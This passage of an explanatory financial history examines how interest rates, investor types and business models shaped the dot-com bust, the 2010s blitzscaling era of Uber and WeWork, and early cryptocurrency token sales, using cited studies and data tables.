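| 1997 | 5.5% | 17.2 | 19.0 | 474 | 174 |
| 1998 | 4.75% | 22.8 | 29.7 | 283 | 113 |
| 1999 | 5.5% | 58.8 | 62.8 | 476 | 370 |
| 2000 | 6.5% | 103.3 | 105.8 | 380 | 261 |
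| 2001 | 1.75% | 41.3 | 37.9 | 80 | 24 |
| 2002 | 1.25% | 21.2 | 7.7 | 66 | 20 |

Venture investment grew almost eighteenfold in five years while interest rates were around 5 percent or higher, and it grew fastest while the Federal Reserve was raising them. It then fell by about 80 percent in two years, during some of the fastest rate cuts the Federal Reserve had ever made.

Companies going public raised less than investors were willing to pay. In 1999 the average newly listed share rose 71 percent on its first day, by Ritter's count. A company receives only the offer price, so the companies that listed that year raised $64.7 billion, while investors who bought at the offer price made $37.1 billion in paper profit on the first day. Some of those companies ran out of cash within two years.

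Investors could still sell companies after the crash, but for much less. The National Venture Capital Association (2014) counts 379 acquisitions of venture-backed companies in 2000 and 365 in 2002. The average price, where known, fell from $327 million to $72 million. Listings of venture-backed companies fell from 238 to 24.

Lower interest rates did little for venture funds in 2001 and 2002 because the funds already had more money than they wanted to invest. The National Venture Capital Association counted $6.9 billion raised in 2002, or $1.9 billion after subtracting reductions in the size of existing funds. Some large funds were returning commitments to their investors. The association also attributed the weak fundraising to the large stock of uninvested commitments from earlier years, which cuts in the policy rate could not reduce.

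### Market share before profit

Much of this money followed a strategy that its supporters called "Get Big Fast". They reasoned that profit could wait because the first company to win a large share of an internet market would keep it: customers would find it hard to leave, and a large company could spread its costs over more sales. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) traces the idea to academic work on markets where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. The business press mostly left out the conditions that economists had attached to the theory. In November 1999, Toby Lenk, who ran the online toy shop eToys, dismissed competition from Toys "R" Us and Wal-Mart on the grounds that eToys had moved first.

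In February 2000, two weeks before the Nasdaq peaked, *Fast capital can speed startup's crash, author warns* (Pitts, 2000) reported Harvard business professor Amar Bhidé's objections to large early investments in startups. He argued that successful companies had usually learned by experimenting while short of cash, and that such investments removed the pressure to experiment.

For several years no one could settle the argument, because everyone expected a company that was getting big fast to lose money. After Christmas 1998, reporters and analysts judged online shops by their customer numbers and sales, and the shops beat forecasts. During 1999 the shops spent more on servers, advertising and customer service staff to prepare for the next Christmas. Sales that Christmas were two to three times those of 1998, yet few internet companies made a profit. They could no longer blame early problems,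 and Goldfarb and colleagues think this news contributed to the fall in share prices in spring 2000.

They use a model of herding to explain how the strategy spread. Each venture investor receives an unreliable private signal about whether a market suits a large company, a small one or none. The investor also sees which size other investors have chosen, but not yet how those investments turned out. After several large investments in a row, the pattern outweighs any single private signal, so everyone invests on a large scale regardless of their own signals. Their choices then no longer reveal those signals to others. The herd can grow as long as results stay hidden, and a single visible failure can break it.

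The model also suggests why funding collapsed instead of moving to smaller, better-chosen companies. Outside investors see results later than venture firms and cannot tell large bets from small ones. They also know that venture firms may take too much risk because the firms share in profits but not in losses. In the paper's worked example, the outside investors withdraw after seeing four failures, just when the venture firms have corrected their mistake. The investors return three periods later, once the smaller projects start to succeed.

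The record broadly fits this story. The average internet investment almost quadrupled between early 1996 and the summer of 2000 and was back at its old level by mid-2002. New money for internet venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. The assumption that outsiders cannot see what venture firms are doing is more doubtful. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that it fits buyers of newly listed shares better than the pension funds and endowments that invest in venture funds.

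### Counting the months of cash

On March 20, 2000, ten days after the Nasdaq's peak, the financial weekly *Barron's* published Willoughby's *Burning Up*, a cover story that tried to work out which internet companies would run out of money first. For the story, the firm Pegasus Research International studied 207 listed internet companies and found that 74 percent had negative cash flow. If each company kept earning and spending as it had in the last quarter of 1999, 51 of them, about a quarter, would use up the cash they held on December 31 within twelve months.

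The article also explained why the share price mattered to companies that were running out of cash. Companies that had already listed could raise more only by selling new shares or convertible bonds, which the lender can exchange for shares. Both sell badly after the share price has fallen. Investors who had bought eToys at up to $80 were reluctant to buy more at $12. Founders and early backers were also selling their own shares, which raised no money for the company. When MyPoints.com, with four months of cash left, sought to sell $185 million of shares to the public, insiders owned 40 percent of them.

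Several of the named companies issued denials. The Register's *Dotcoms deny they are running out of cash* (2000) covered them the next day, and InternetNews' *Gloomy Internet Study Still Attracting Attention* reported criticism of the method from VerticalNet and others. The criticism had merit because the study ignored money raised after December. VerticalNet, for example, had just received $100 million from Microsoft, as Willoughby acknowledged. The later history of eight companies in the article is a fairer test.

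| Company | Months of cash left, March 2000 article | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CDNow (music) | under 1 | Sold to the media group Bertelsmann in 2000 |
| Peapod (groceries) | about 1 | The supermarket group Ahold bought control in 2000 |
| drkoop.com (health advice) | 3 | Bankrupt, December 2001 |
| Egghead.com (electronics) | 4.4 | Bankrupt, August 2001 |
| FTD.com (flowers) | 6 | Survived |
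| Amazon (books and general retail) | 10, before new bonds | Survived |
| PurchasePro (business purchasing) | 10.2 | Bankrupt, September 2002 |
| eToys (toys) | 11 | Bankrupt, March 2001 |

The ranking identified companies in danger but was poor at predicting dates, because managers could cut spending or find a rescuer. Only eToys failed roughly on schedule. A later Pegasus study, reported in CFO, a magazine for finance managers, found the same thing. Its top 15 companies had been due to run out of cash in the last quarter of 2000. Many had taken "evasive action", but few had fixed the underlying problem. *Internet Companies Rapidly Consuming Cash* (Olavsrud, 2000) reported that only 14 of 339 internet companies had stopped burning cash in the second quarter of 2000.

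Three months after the first article, Willoughby wrote in *Up In Smoke* that the companies' main weakness was their dependence on stock market investors who would keep funding them. This financing risk affected listed companies as well as startups.

### Amazon and Webvan

Amazon sold books, music and a growing range of other goods at a loss, and in March 2000 it looked vulnerable. In February it had sold 690 million euros (about $690 million) of ten-year convertible bonds in Europe at a fixed 6.875 percent, when the policy rate was 5.75 percent. Willoughby described Amazon's terms as unusually generous to lenders and reported that the market for internet convertibles was beginning to close.

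Amazon's accounts show how it used the time it had gained. Burn here means the cash used by operations plus spending on buildings and equipment.

| | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales ($ million) | 1,640 | 2,762 | 3,122 |
| Gross margin | 17.7% | 23.7% | 25.6% |
| Net loss ($ million) | 720 | 1,411 | 567 |
| Cash burn ($ million) | 378 | 265 | 170 |
| Cash and securities at year end ($ million) | 706 | 1,101 | 997 |

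Barron's estimated that Amazon had enough cash for ten months before the bond sale and 21 months after it. The 21 months probably covered all of Amazon's cash, including the bond money, which implies a burn of about $63 million a month. If they covered the bond money alone, the burn would be $33 million a month, and ten months' cash would be $330 million, less than half of what Amazon held. Amazon actually burned about $18 million a month over the next two years.

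It managed this by growing more slowly. Sales rose 68 percent in 2000 and 13 percent in 2001, and in January 2001 Amazon cut 1,300 jobs and said it would close a warehouse. Its gross margin was positive and improving, so each extra sale helped pay for the warehouses it already had. The net loss was much larger than the burn partly because it included the falling value of other startups Amazon had bought or invested in, among them the failed Pets.com. In the last quarter of 2001 Amazon made its first profit, $5 million on sales of $1.1 billion.

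The bond sale may still have saved Amazon. A retailer's cash peaks at the end of December, when customers have paid for their presents but the retailer has not yet paid its suppliers. By the end of March 2001, Amazon's cash and securities had fallen to $643 million, about as much as the bond sale had raised. Without the sale, Amazon would have had almost nothing left, at a time when few investors would have lent to it. Amazon resembled Orchard, the invented company whose customers eventually repay the cost of winning them, but it had to raise the money while investors were still willing to lend.

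Webvan, an online grocer, began deliveries in the San Francisco area in 1999 and raised about $375 million by going public that November. It set out to be first in many cities at once and hired the engineering company Bechtel to build up to 26 automated warehouses for about $1 billion. In 2000 it lost $453 million on sales of $178 million, or about $2.50 for each dollar of groceries sold. Webvan would have lost more than $270 million that year even if its suppliers had given it the food for free, because it was paying for vans, drivers and half-empty warehouses. It closed in July 2001, after losing about $800 million in all.

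Amazon could reduce its losses by spending less on growth, but Webvan had already built capacity for customers it did not have. Each new city was also an expensive test, and investors learned little from it until the warehouse was running. The same difficulty drove venture firms away from solar and biofuel plants. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, in strategy+business, contrasts Webvan with FreshDirect, a New York grocer that redesigned its supply chain in one location and put off expansion until the model worked. FreshDirect had the same kind of customers and the same technology, so selling food online cannot by itself explain Webvan's failure.

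### Lending to customers and building too much

Telecommunications companies, which were laying the cables that would carry internet traffic, raised far more money than online shops did, much of it as debt. Some of the money came from the companies that sold them equipment, a practice called supplier financing that has returned in the AI boom.

Suppose a supplier makes a switch for $60 and sells it for $100 to a young phone company, lending it the full price. The supplier reports a sale of $100 and a profit of $40, although it has received no cash. If the phone company later fails and the supplier recovers only $20 of the loan, the supplier has lost $40 on the switch. The same loan led to both the sale and the loss, so a supplier that lends to many young customers reports growth first and bad debts later.

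Lucent, the equipment maker that AT&T had spun off in 1996, had promised its customers about $8 billion in financing by 2000. One of them was WinStar, which sold wireless phone and internet connections to businesses and had a credit line from Lucent of up to $2 billion. WinStar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, blaming Lucent for refusing to lend it another $90 million. By then Lucent had cut its reported revenue for one quarter of 2000 by $679 million, partly because of a sale to WinStar. Lucent's customers most needed its loans when other lenders were withdrawing, but by then Lucent was in trouble too.

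Global Crossing, founded in 1997, borrowed to lay fibre-optic cables under the oceans and between cities. Its rivals were building along many of the same routes, each expecting a share of the same future traffic. Many relied on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling roughly once a year. As the cables came into service, the price of capacity collapsed and most of the fibre lay unused.

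Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion, when the policy rate was 1.75 percent. The low rate did not help because the company had fixed its borrowing costs during the boom and lenders no longer had confidence in its sales. Amazon owed about $2 billion, but its sales kept growing each year. After the companies that built the cables failed, internet companies used the cables at low cost, but Global Crossing's shareholders got nothing from this.

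### How many companies survived

Of 788 internet companies that Goldfarb and colleagues followed to 2004, 48 percent were still operating, either independently or inside a company that had bought them. That is a higher survival rate than many accounts of the crash suggest. The sample was drawn from 1,142 startups that had sent business plans to a single American venture fund, which rejected most of them, and it included only internet companies that had launched a website with something to sell.

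Among dot-com companies that survived to the end of 1999, an average of 14 percent exited each year, an ordinary rate for a new industry. Carmakers exited at 15 percent a year from 1900 to 1909 and at 21 percent in the shakeout of 1910 and 1911. The yearly rate for tire makers was 10 percent before their industry's crisis and 30 percent in 1921. It was 15 percent for television makers in the early 1950s and about 6 percent for penicillin producers.

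The study's 48 percent survival figure leaves out 205 internet startups that never launched, and counting those as failures would lower it to about 38 percent. The researchers also treated a site nobody had updated for years as dead, which lowers the figure, and the sample may lean towards weaker companies, which would lower it too. All the plans came through one fund in the northeastern United States, although the venture-backed companies among them resembled venture-backed companies elsewhere.

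Forty-one percent of the companies had raised private funding, but neither having funding nor the amount raised made a measurable difference to survival. One version of the test suggested that funded companies were 22 percent more likely to close, though the evidence for this was weak. Venture firms presumably pick better companies, which should have made the funded ones look more likely to survive. But they may also close companies that their founders would have kept running as modest businesses.

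Survival also did not guarantee investors a good return. Goldfarb and colleagues looked separately at 138 companies that had each raised at least $3 million, for a total of $2.92 billion. By 2004, half had closed and 17 had been sold or listed. Together these 86 companies returned minus 44.5 percent a year. Even if each of the 52 still running had later sold for as much as the average successful exit, all 138 together would have returned only about 11 percent a year.

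Venture investors' returns depended heavily on when they invested. The economist Hendershott, cited by Goldfarb and colleagues, found that a dollar of venture money put into dot-com companies between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Almost all the gain came from a handful of investments made between 1995 and 1997. Those early investors had paid low prices and could sell before the crash, but most of the money was invested after 1997.

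Goldfarb and colleagues go further and argue that the boom produced too few internet companies. In their account, people with modest plans stayed out because they believed the first large company would take the whole market. This would explain the high survival rate, which is their only direct evidence, but so would other things, such as the low cost of running a small website.

### Why share prices rose and fell so far

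Internet shares returned more than 1,000 percent between early 1998 and February 2000. *DotCom Mania*, by Ofek and Richardson, attributes their high prices to restrictions on short selling, in which an investor who thinks a share is too expensive borrows it, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. By early 2000 internet shares had become hard to borrow, so pessimists could not act on their views and optimists set the price.

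Expiring lockups also brought pessimists into the market. When a company lists, its founders, employees and early investors usually agree not to sell their shares for about six months, a period known as a lockup. Hundreds of companies listed in 1999, so hundreds of lockups expired in the first half of 2000, and by that summer almost $300 billion of internet shares had become free to sell. The study's internet index fell from 1,030 to 430 between March 1 and April 30, 2000. Before the crash, shares had done up to 33 percent worse than the index in the six months after their own lockups ended. The timing suggests that expiring lockups may have contributed to the crash, although many other things happened that spring.

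Pastor and Veronesi argue that the peak can be explained without irrational optimism. A share gains more value from high growth than it loses from low growth, so uncertainty about growth makes it more valuable. The simplest formula divides next year's dividend by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. At a required return of 20 percent, a company certain to grow 14 percent a year is worth 16.7 times its next dividend. If it is equally likely to grow at 10 or 18 percent, it is worth either 10 or 50 times, an average of 30. If investors later learn that the rate is 10 percent, the company loses two-thirds of its value, even though their earlier valuation was reasonable. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies the argument to AI shares.

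Pastor and Veronesi tested whether uncertainty about future profit could explain Nasdaq prices at the peak, when the companies' market value was 8.55 times their book value, the accounting value of their assets minus their debts. They assumed that Nasdaq companies would earn 3 percentage points more on their book value than older companies for about 20 years, and that investors wanted 3 points more from shares in general than from safe bonds. Their model gives a ratio of 4.87 if future profit is certain. Moderate uncertainty raises the ratio to 8.55 and implies yearly price swings of about 47 percent, close to what the index showed in 2000.

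The model is least able to explain the most extreme prices of the boom. It can justify the prices of Amazon and the travel site Priceline only by assuming so much uncertainty that their shares should have had annual volatility of roughly 150 percent and 190 percent, respectively. It does much better with the index as a whole, which included large, profitable companies such as Microsoft and Intel.

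Option prices also count against the uncertainty explanation for internet shares. An investor can combine options with a safe bond to copy the payoff of a share. Ofek and Richardson found that the internet share cost more than its copy in 36 percent of the cases they checked, compared with 24 percent for other shares. Restrictions on short selling can explain this gap, but doubt about growth cannot, because it affects the share and the copy equally. Uncertainty therefore seems to explain the high prices of large technology companies, while young internet companies seem to have been overpriced because pessimists could not easily bet against them.

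### What the higher rates contributed

The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate by 1.75 percentage points between June 1999 and May 2000. Ma and Zimmermann estimate that a surprise increase of one point lowers venture investment by up to 25 percent. Even if the whole increase had been a surprise, their estimate would imply a fall of up to about 40 percent. Venture investment fell twice as much from 2000 to 2002, and the Federal Reserve had reversed the whole increase by the spring of 2001.

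Interest rates explain little of the timing either. The policy rate was 5.75 percent when the Nasdaq peaked, only a quarter of a point above its level for much of the boom. It rose by another quarter of a point during the two months in which the internet index more than halved.

Pastor and Veronesi's argument implies that rates matter more than they would under ordinary discounting. In the example above, raising the required return from 20 to 22 percent cuts the value of the company with certain growth by 25 percent and that of the company with uncertain growth by 44 percent. The formula exaggerates both falls because it assumes that growth lasts forever, but it is right that shares whose value depends on a small chance of enormous growth fall most when investors require a higher return.

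Higher rates probably made the boom more fragile, but the news about profits, the wave of insider selling and the loss of faith in the strategy of getting big fast did more to end it. The 2001 recession deepened the fall by reducing customer spending. Cuts in the policy rate gave investors no reason to resume funding once they had stopped believing that someone else would fund the next round.

### The boom by the five comparison facts

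Individuals supplied an unusually large share of the money. According to Ofek and Richardson, institutions held 25.9 percent of the typical internet company's shares in March 2000, compared with 40.2 percent for other companies. The largest pension funds had 2.3 percent of their shareholdings in internet companies, about half the sector's weight in the market. Investors committed money to venture funds for years, but the companies those funds backed depended on a stock market where investors could change their minds within weeks.

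Part of the revenue also came from customers that themselves depended on the boom's funding. Thirty-six percent of the companies in Goldfarb and colleagues' sample planned to earn money from advertising, and other startups were heavy buyers of it. Equipment makers sold to phone companies that relied on borrowed money. These sales shrank along with the funding, whereas Amazon's came from households.

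| Fact | 1995 to 2002 |
|---|---|
| Policy rate | 4.75 to 6.5 percent from 1995 to 2000, 5.75 percent at the Nasdaq's peak, 1.25 percent at the end of 2002 |
| Who supplied the money | Venture funds, individual buyers of listed shares and, in telecommunications, lenders and suppliers |
| Source of revenue | Households for online shops; often other startups for advertising sites and equipment makers |
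| Borrowing | Mostly convertible bonds at internet companies, heavy debt at telecommunications companies |
| Survival | 48 percent of launched internet startups still operating in 2004 |

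## 2009 to 2021: cheap money and growth before profit

The Federal Reserve cut its policy rate to almost zero in December 2008, during the financial crisis, and held it there for seven years. It then gradually raised the rate to 2.25 to 2.5 percent by the end of 2018, lowered it a little in 2019, and returned it to almost zero in March 2020, when the pandemic began. By 2021 startups were raising far more money than in the dot-com boom, much of it from investors who had seldom bought shares in private companies before.

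### From $45 billion a year to $330 billion

The venture figures in the table come from the *Q4 2021 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2022), a report by the data firm PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). A megadeal is a funding round of $100 million or more. Nontraditional investors are investors other than venture firms, such as hedge funds, mutual funds, buyout funds, corporations and government investment funds. Their column counts the full value of every deal that included at least one of them, so it overstates how much they invested.

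| Year | Policy rate at year end | Venture investment ($ billion) | Megadeals | Share in deals with nontraditional investors | New money for venture funds ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0–0.25% | 45.4 | 46 | 56% | 23.4 |
| 2012 | 0–0.25% | 41.6 | 26 | 53% | 25.3 |
| 2013 | 0–0.25% | 49.1 | 39 | 54% | 22.3 |
| 2014 | 0–0.25% | 74.0 | 88 | 65% | 39.2 |
| 2015 | 0.25–0.5% | 85.8 | 108 | 70% | 42.2 |
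| 2016 | 0.5–0.75% | 82.6 | 86 | 70% | 50.4 |
| 2017 | 1.25–1.5% | 88.4 | 113 | 66% | 44.5 |
| 2018 | 2.25–2.5% | 144.2 | 214 | 75% | 73.6 |
| 2019 | 1.5–1.75% | 144.5 | 253 | 68% | 70.6 |
| 2020 | 0–0.25% | 166.6 | 335 | 76% | 86.9 |
| 2021 | 0–0.25% | 329.6 | 819 | 77% | 128.3 |

Venture investment barely grew between 2011 and 2013, when the Federal Reserve held its policy rate near zero, and it jumped 63 percent in 2018, when the Fed raised the rate four times. Long-term rates fit this pattern somewhat better. The ten-year Treasury yield peaked at a little over 3 percent in 2018, about half its level in early 2000, so safe bonds were still a weak alternative to venture funds.

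Falling interest rates cannot explain the rise in startup valuations in 2021. The median late-stage startup's valuation before new investment rose from $65 million in 2020 to $114.5 million in 2021, even though the policy rate was already near zero and the ten-year yield rose. Exits are a more likely cause. In 2021, 296 venture-backed companies went public, some by merging with a SPAC, a shell company that lists first and then looks for a business to merge with. Venture-backed companies that went public or were acquired that year were worth $774 billion in total, up from $289 billion in 2020. Cryptocurrency companies also received some of the money invested that year.

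Megadeals accounted for 58 percent of the money invested in 2021, up from 23 percent in 2011, though they made up under 5 percent of the deals in 2021. Venture firms alone could not have paid for rounds of that size.

### Who paid for the late rounds

Pension funds supplied money through the venture and buyout funds they invest in. Bond, Comstock and Sullivan report in *Evolution and Growth* (2025) that the median US public pension fund aimed to hold none of its assets in private equity and private loans in 2001, 6 percent in 2011 and 10 percent in 2023. Its target for bonds and similar assets fell from 30 percent to 23 percent. The researchers attribute much of this shift to the decade of very low rates.

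In *The Rise of Alternatives*, Begenau, Liang and Siriwardane (2023) doubt that low rates alone explain why pension funds moved into private assets. Private equity, property, hedge funds and similar assets grew from 13 to 40 percent of US public pension funds' risky investments between 2001 and 2021. A search for yield explains why a fund takes more risk, but not why it does so through private funds, since it could buy more listed shares instead. They found almost no link between a pension fund's shortage of money and its move into these assets. British company pension funds made the same move while cutting their risky investments by more than half. The best predictor was which consultant advised the fund, and consultants had come to expect more from private assets.

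Low rates probably did push pension funds to take more risk in general. *Reach for Yield by U.S. Public Pension Funds* (2019), by Lu, Pritsker and colleagues, links as much as a third of the funds' total risk to low rates and underfunding together. If Begenau and colleagues are right, though, pension funds won't necessarily move money back into bonds when rates rise, as long as they still believe in private assets.

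Mutual funds, which pool savers' money and mostly buy listed shares, invested directly in private companies. Kwon, Lowry and Qian (2017), in *Mutual Fund Investments in Private Firms*, found that they had invested in fewer than 5 percent of the venture-backed companies that went public between 1995 and 2010, and in 36 percent of those that went public in 2016. In the funding rounds they joined after 2010, they supplied about a third of the money on average. Savers can withdraw from most mutual funds on any day, even though shares in a private company may take years to sell. *Mutual Funds As Venture Capitalists?* found that rounds that included mutual funds gave investors fewer board seats but stronger rights to get their money back and stronger rights tied to a listing.

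Low interest rates were again one of several reasons investors put money into startups. *Private or Public Equity?* (Ewens and Farre-Mensa, 2022) points to a 1996 law that made it easier for private funds to grow large. It also suggests that fund managers who were losing customers to cheap index funds bought shares in startups to stand out. Founders could insist on staying private because they now kept more of their companies after the first funding round. Late-stage investment in venture-backed companies rose from $14.2 billion in 2002 to $80 billion in 2019, adjusted for inflation.

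The largest new investor was SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group run by Masayoshi Son. In May 2017 it announced that its Vision Fund had commitments of more than $93 billion (SoftBank, 2017), over twice what all US venture funds raised that year. SoftBank promised $28 billion, part of it in shares of the chip designer ARM. Saudi Arabia's state fund promised up to $45 billion and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala $15 billion (Gulf Business, *Saudi/Abu Dhabi-backed SoftBank fund closes with $93bn of capital*, 2017). SoftBank planned to make the fund its main vehicle for investments above $100 million.

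With this money available, companies put off going public. The average age of newly listed technology companies rose from 4.5 years in 1999 to more than 12 in 2020, according to a study cited in *Private Market Investing*, a page from Hamilton Lane, which sells such investments. Kwon and colleagues estimate that mutual fund money kept companies that eventually listed or found a buyer private about 2.4 years longer. They compared companies whose venture firms already had contacts at mutual funds with those whose venture firms did not. The estimate could be too high if well-connected firms also tend to back companies that would have waited anyway.

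Staying private longer changed companies' financing risk. Unlike the listed dot-coms, a loss-making company in the 2010s could go a decade without depending on the stock market if a few very large investors kept funding it.

### The argument for blitzscaling

Reid Hoffman, a cofounder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture firm Greylock, named this way of building companies "blitzscaling" and developed a theory of it. *Blitzscaling*, his 2018 book with Chris Yeh, defines it as putting speed ahead of efficiency while the outcome is still uncertain. *The Blitzscaling Basics* (Hoffman and Yeh, 2019) recommends it to startups that already have an outstanding product, a clear and sizable market and a strong way of reaching customers. The founders accept waste and wrong decisions because, in Hoffman and Yeh's view, moving too slowly would do more harm.

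The argument resembles the dot-com era's "Get Big Fast", though Hoffman said in a talk recorded in the Computer History Museum's *Blitzscaling* that growing fast matters more than being first.

SoBrief, a book-summary site, lists the features Hoffman and Yeh look for: a large market, good distribution, high gross margin and network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. High gross margin lets later sales repay early losses, as Orchard's do. Network effects keep customers from leaving once the company stops subsidising them. Without network effects, a rival can wait for the company to raise its price and then undercut it.

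Hoffman and Yeh recommend blitzscaling when competition is intense, because speed matters then. But the losses pay off only if rivals later weaken, and cheap money made it easy for rivals to raise billions too. A continuing need for subsidies can also be a sign that a company's network effects are weak. Google, by contrast, was profitable within about two years of its 1999 funding round.

### Uber

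Uber, founded in 2009, matches riders with drivers who use their own cars. For years it kept fares low and paid drivers bonuses to attract both groups in each new city. By the end of 2022 its accumulated net losses had reached about $33 billion. Uber had network effects, but they were local, and many riders and drivers also had a rival's app on their phones. It sold its Chinese business in 2016 and its Southeast Asian business in 2018, each to a well-funded local rival in return for a stake in that rival.

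Uber went public in May 2019 at $45 a share, raising $8.1 billion. The shares fell about 8 percent on the first day, but the money raised mattered more than the share price. Uber ended 2019 with about $11.3 billion in cash and short-term investments and burned about $4.1 billion over the next two years, as the pandemic reduced demand for rides. Without the listing, it would have started 2020 with around $3 billion and would have had to raise more during the pandemic. Amazon's bond sale in February 2000 had given Amazon time in the same way.

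Uber began changing its costs and prices during the pandemic, and higher interest rates later reinforced the change. In 2020 it cut about 6,700 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff, and handed its self-driving unit to another company. By spring 2021 an average ride with Uber or its rival Lyft cost about 40 percent more than a year earlier, according to the data firm Rakuten Intelligence, largely because drivers were scarce. In May 2022, with interest rates rising and technology shares falling, chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi told employees that investors now wanted free cash flow, and that Uber would cut its least efficient marketing and bonuses and hire sparingly.

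City AM's *Uber reports first ever full-year operating profit* puts the company's operating profit at $1.1 billion in 2023, after a loss of $1.8 billion in 2022. The 2023 profit was about 12 cents a trip across 9.4 billion trips, including food deliveries, on an average booking of nearly $15. The year before, Uber had lost about 24 cents a trip. A company that sets its own fares and bonuses can make a 36-cent change like this without raising outside money.

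Uber's net results swing much more, from a $9.1 billion loss in 2022 to a $1.9 billion profit in 2023 (Malay Mail, 2024), because they include changes in the value of its stakes in other companies. In February 2024 Uber announced its first share buyback, of up to $7 billion (Lung, 2024, *Uber's first profitable year brings another milestone*).

Investors did less well than the company. An investor who bought at the listing price had earned about 7 percent a year by the end of 2023, roughly half the return of the Nasdaq index.

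### WeWork

WeWork leased office floors, fitted them out and rented desks and rooms to freelancers, startups and large employers. In January 2019 SoftBank invested another $2 billion at a valuation of $47 billion. The company had lost $1.6 billion in 2018 on revenue of $1.8 billion, according to Fortune's *What WeWork's IPO Prospectus Tells Us About Its Business* (2019).

WeWork's August 2019 prospectus showed that the company had promised landlords $47.2 billion in future rent, on leases of about 15 years. Customers had committed to pay WeWork $4.0 billion, less than 9 percent of that. CFN's *Here's Everything You Need To Know From WeWork's Landmark IPO Prospectus* pointed out that most members could leave with as little as a month's notice, while most of the leases did not let WeWork leave early.

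WeWork's managers gave the same answer as Orchard, that new buildings lose money at first and earn it back later. They wrote that buildings open long enough to fill up were 89 percent occupied, well above the break-even level. Large employers made up 40 percent of members, and the average commitment had almost doubled to more than 15 months. The answer was reasonable as long as the buildings stayed full.

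Investors were not persuaded, and they also disliked founder Adam Neumann's control over the company and his leasing it buildings he partly owned. By September bankers were discussing a valuation of $10 billion to $12 billion. Neumann resigned as chief executive, and WeWork withdrew the listing at the end of the month. The Federal Reserve had cut its rate twice that summer, so high interest rates did not cause the withdrawal. SoftBank rescued the company with a package of about $9.5 billion.

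WeWork finally went public in October 2021 by merging with a SPAC, in a deal that valued it at about $9 billion including debt. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2023, when the policy rate was 5.25 to 5.5 percent.

### The same shock, with different bills

The pandemic hit both companies within a year of their attempts to list. The value of Uber's ride bookings was 75 percent lower in the second quarter of 2020 than a year earlier. WeWork's occupancy fell from 72 percent to 47 percent during 2020.

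An invented example shows why the smaller drop did more lasting damage. Suppose an office company earns $100 when its building is 89 percent full and pays $60 in rent and $25 in other fixed costs, leaving a profit of $15. At 47 percent full, it earns about $53, still pays $85 and loses $32. Now suppose a ride company earns $100 in fares, spends $85 on drivers and other trip costs, and has $10 in fixed costs, leaving a profit of $5. If its fares also fall to $53, its trip costs fall to $45 and it loses $2.

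Uber was also partly lucky that its food deliveries grew quickly in 2020. But its drivers owned the cars, so its main obligations ended with each trip, and it could raise fares in one city, drop bonuses in another and leave a country. If WeWork raised its prices, members could leave with a month's notice and rent from a landlord with empty floors, and WeWork still owed rent on any building it closed.

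Bankruptcy gave WeWork a way out of its leases, because a US court can let a bankrupt company abandon them. By the time WeWork emerged from bankruptcy in June 2024, it had cut its future rent by more than $12 billion, about half. Its shareholders lost almost everything. Some AI companies have since signed multi-year contracts for computing capacity, which can bind them as WeWork's leases did.

### What became of the late investors

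When rates rose, SoftBank's Vision Fund business lost a record $26.2 billion in the year to March 2022 (Nussey, 2022, *SoftBank Vision Fund posts $26 billion loss; Son pledges defence*) and about $32 billion the year after (Verdict, *SoftBank's Vision Fund records historic losses as global venture capital declines*). Returns depended heavily on when the money was invested, as they had for dot-com investors. In March 2023 SoftBank still showed a total gain of $11.4 billion on the first fund, which began buying in 2017, but a loss of $18.3 billion on the second, which did much of its buying near the 2021 peak.

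By March 2026 SoftBank's second fund had a total gain of $21.8 billion. SoftBank reports that the fund gained $44.7 billion in the last year, mostly in unrealized gains on its stake in OpenAI. Without that year, the fund would have had a loss of about $23 billion.

Other newcomers stayed away for longer. Crossover investors, such as hedge funds and mutual funds that mainly buy listed shares, made fewer venture deals in 2025 than in any year since 2020, according to the *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026).

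| Fact | 2009 to 2021 |
|---|---|
| Policy rate | Almost zero until late 2015 and again from March 2020, with a peak of 2.25 to 2.5 percent at the end of 2018 |
| Who supplied the money | Venture funds, joined in late rounds by mutual funds, hedge funds, corporations and the Vision Fund's state backers |
| Source of revenue | Households at Uber; large employers, small firms and other startups at WeWork |
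| Borrowing | Mostly shares, though WeWork's leases bound it much as debt would |
| Survival | Uber profitable from 2023; WeWork bankrupt the same year and reorganised in 2024 |

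## 2017 to 2022: the cryptocurrency boom

Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens that people can hold and trade without a bank, because a network of computers keeps a shared record, or blockchain, of who owns them. Bitcoin, which began in 2009, is the oldest and largest. The total value of all tokens rose in two waves, from about $20 billion in 2016 to almost $3 trillion in November 2021. In 2017 and 2018, startups raised billions of dollars by selling new tokens to the public, while the Federal Reserve was slowly raising its policy rate. A much larger boom followed in 2020 and 2021, when the rate was near zero. That boom ended as the Federal Reserve raised the rate by more than four percentage points in 2022.

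### Raising money by selling tokens

In a token sale, or initial coin offering, a startup publishes a plan for a service and creates tokens that customers will later use to pay for it. Buyers send bitcoin or ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and a program on the network sends them tokens in return. Buyers get no shares, interest or right to repayment, so they profit only if the token's price rises and they can sell it on an exchange.

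Suppose a startup called Lantern creates 100 million tokens and sells 40 million of them at 50 cents each. It raises $20 million, its founders still own the whole company, and it keeps 60 million tokens to pay staff and partners. Receiving all the money at once protects Lantern from a funding drought, but the company loses the benefits of funding in stages. Filecoin, a file storage network, raised about $257 million in 2017 by selling tokens and opened three years later.

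The protection was weaker for a company that kept its money in ether. If Lantern spends $500,000 a month, $20 million lasts 40 months. Ether fell from about $1,400 in January 2018 to about $85 that December, which would have cut $20 million held in ether to about $1.2 million, less than three months of spending. The tokens Lantern had kept for its staff would probably have lost most of their value too.

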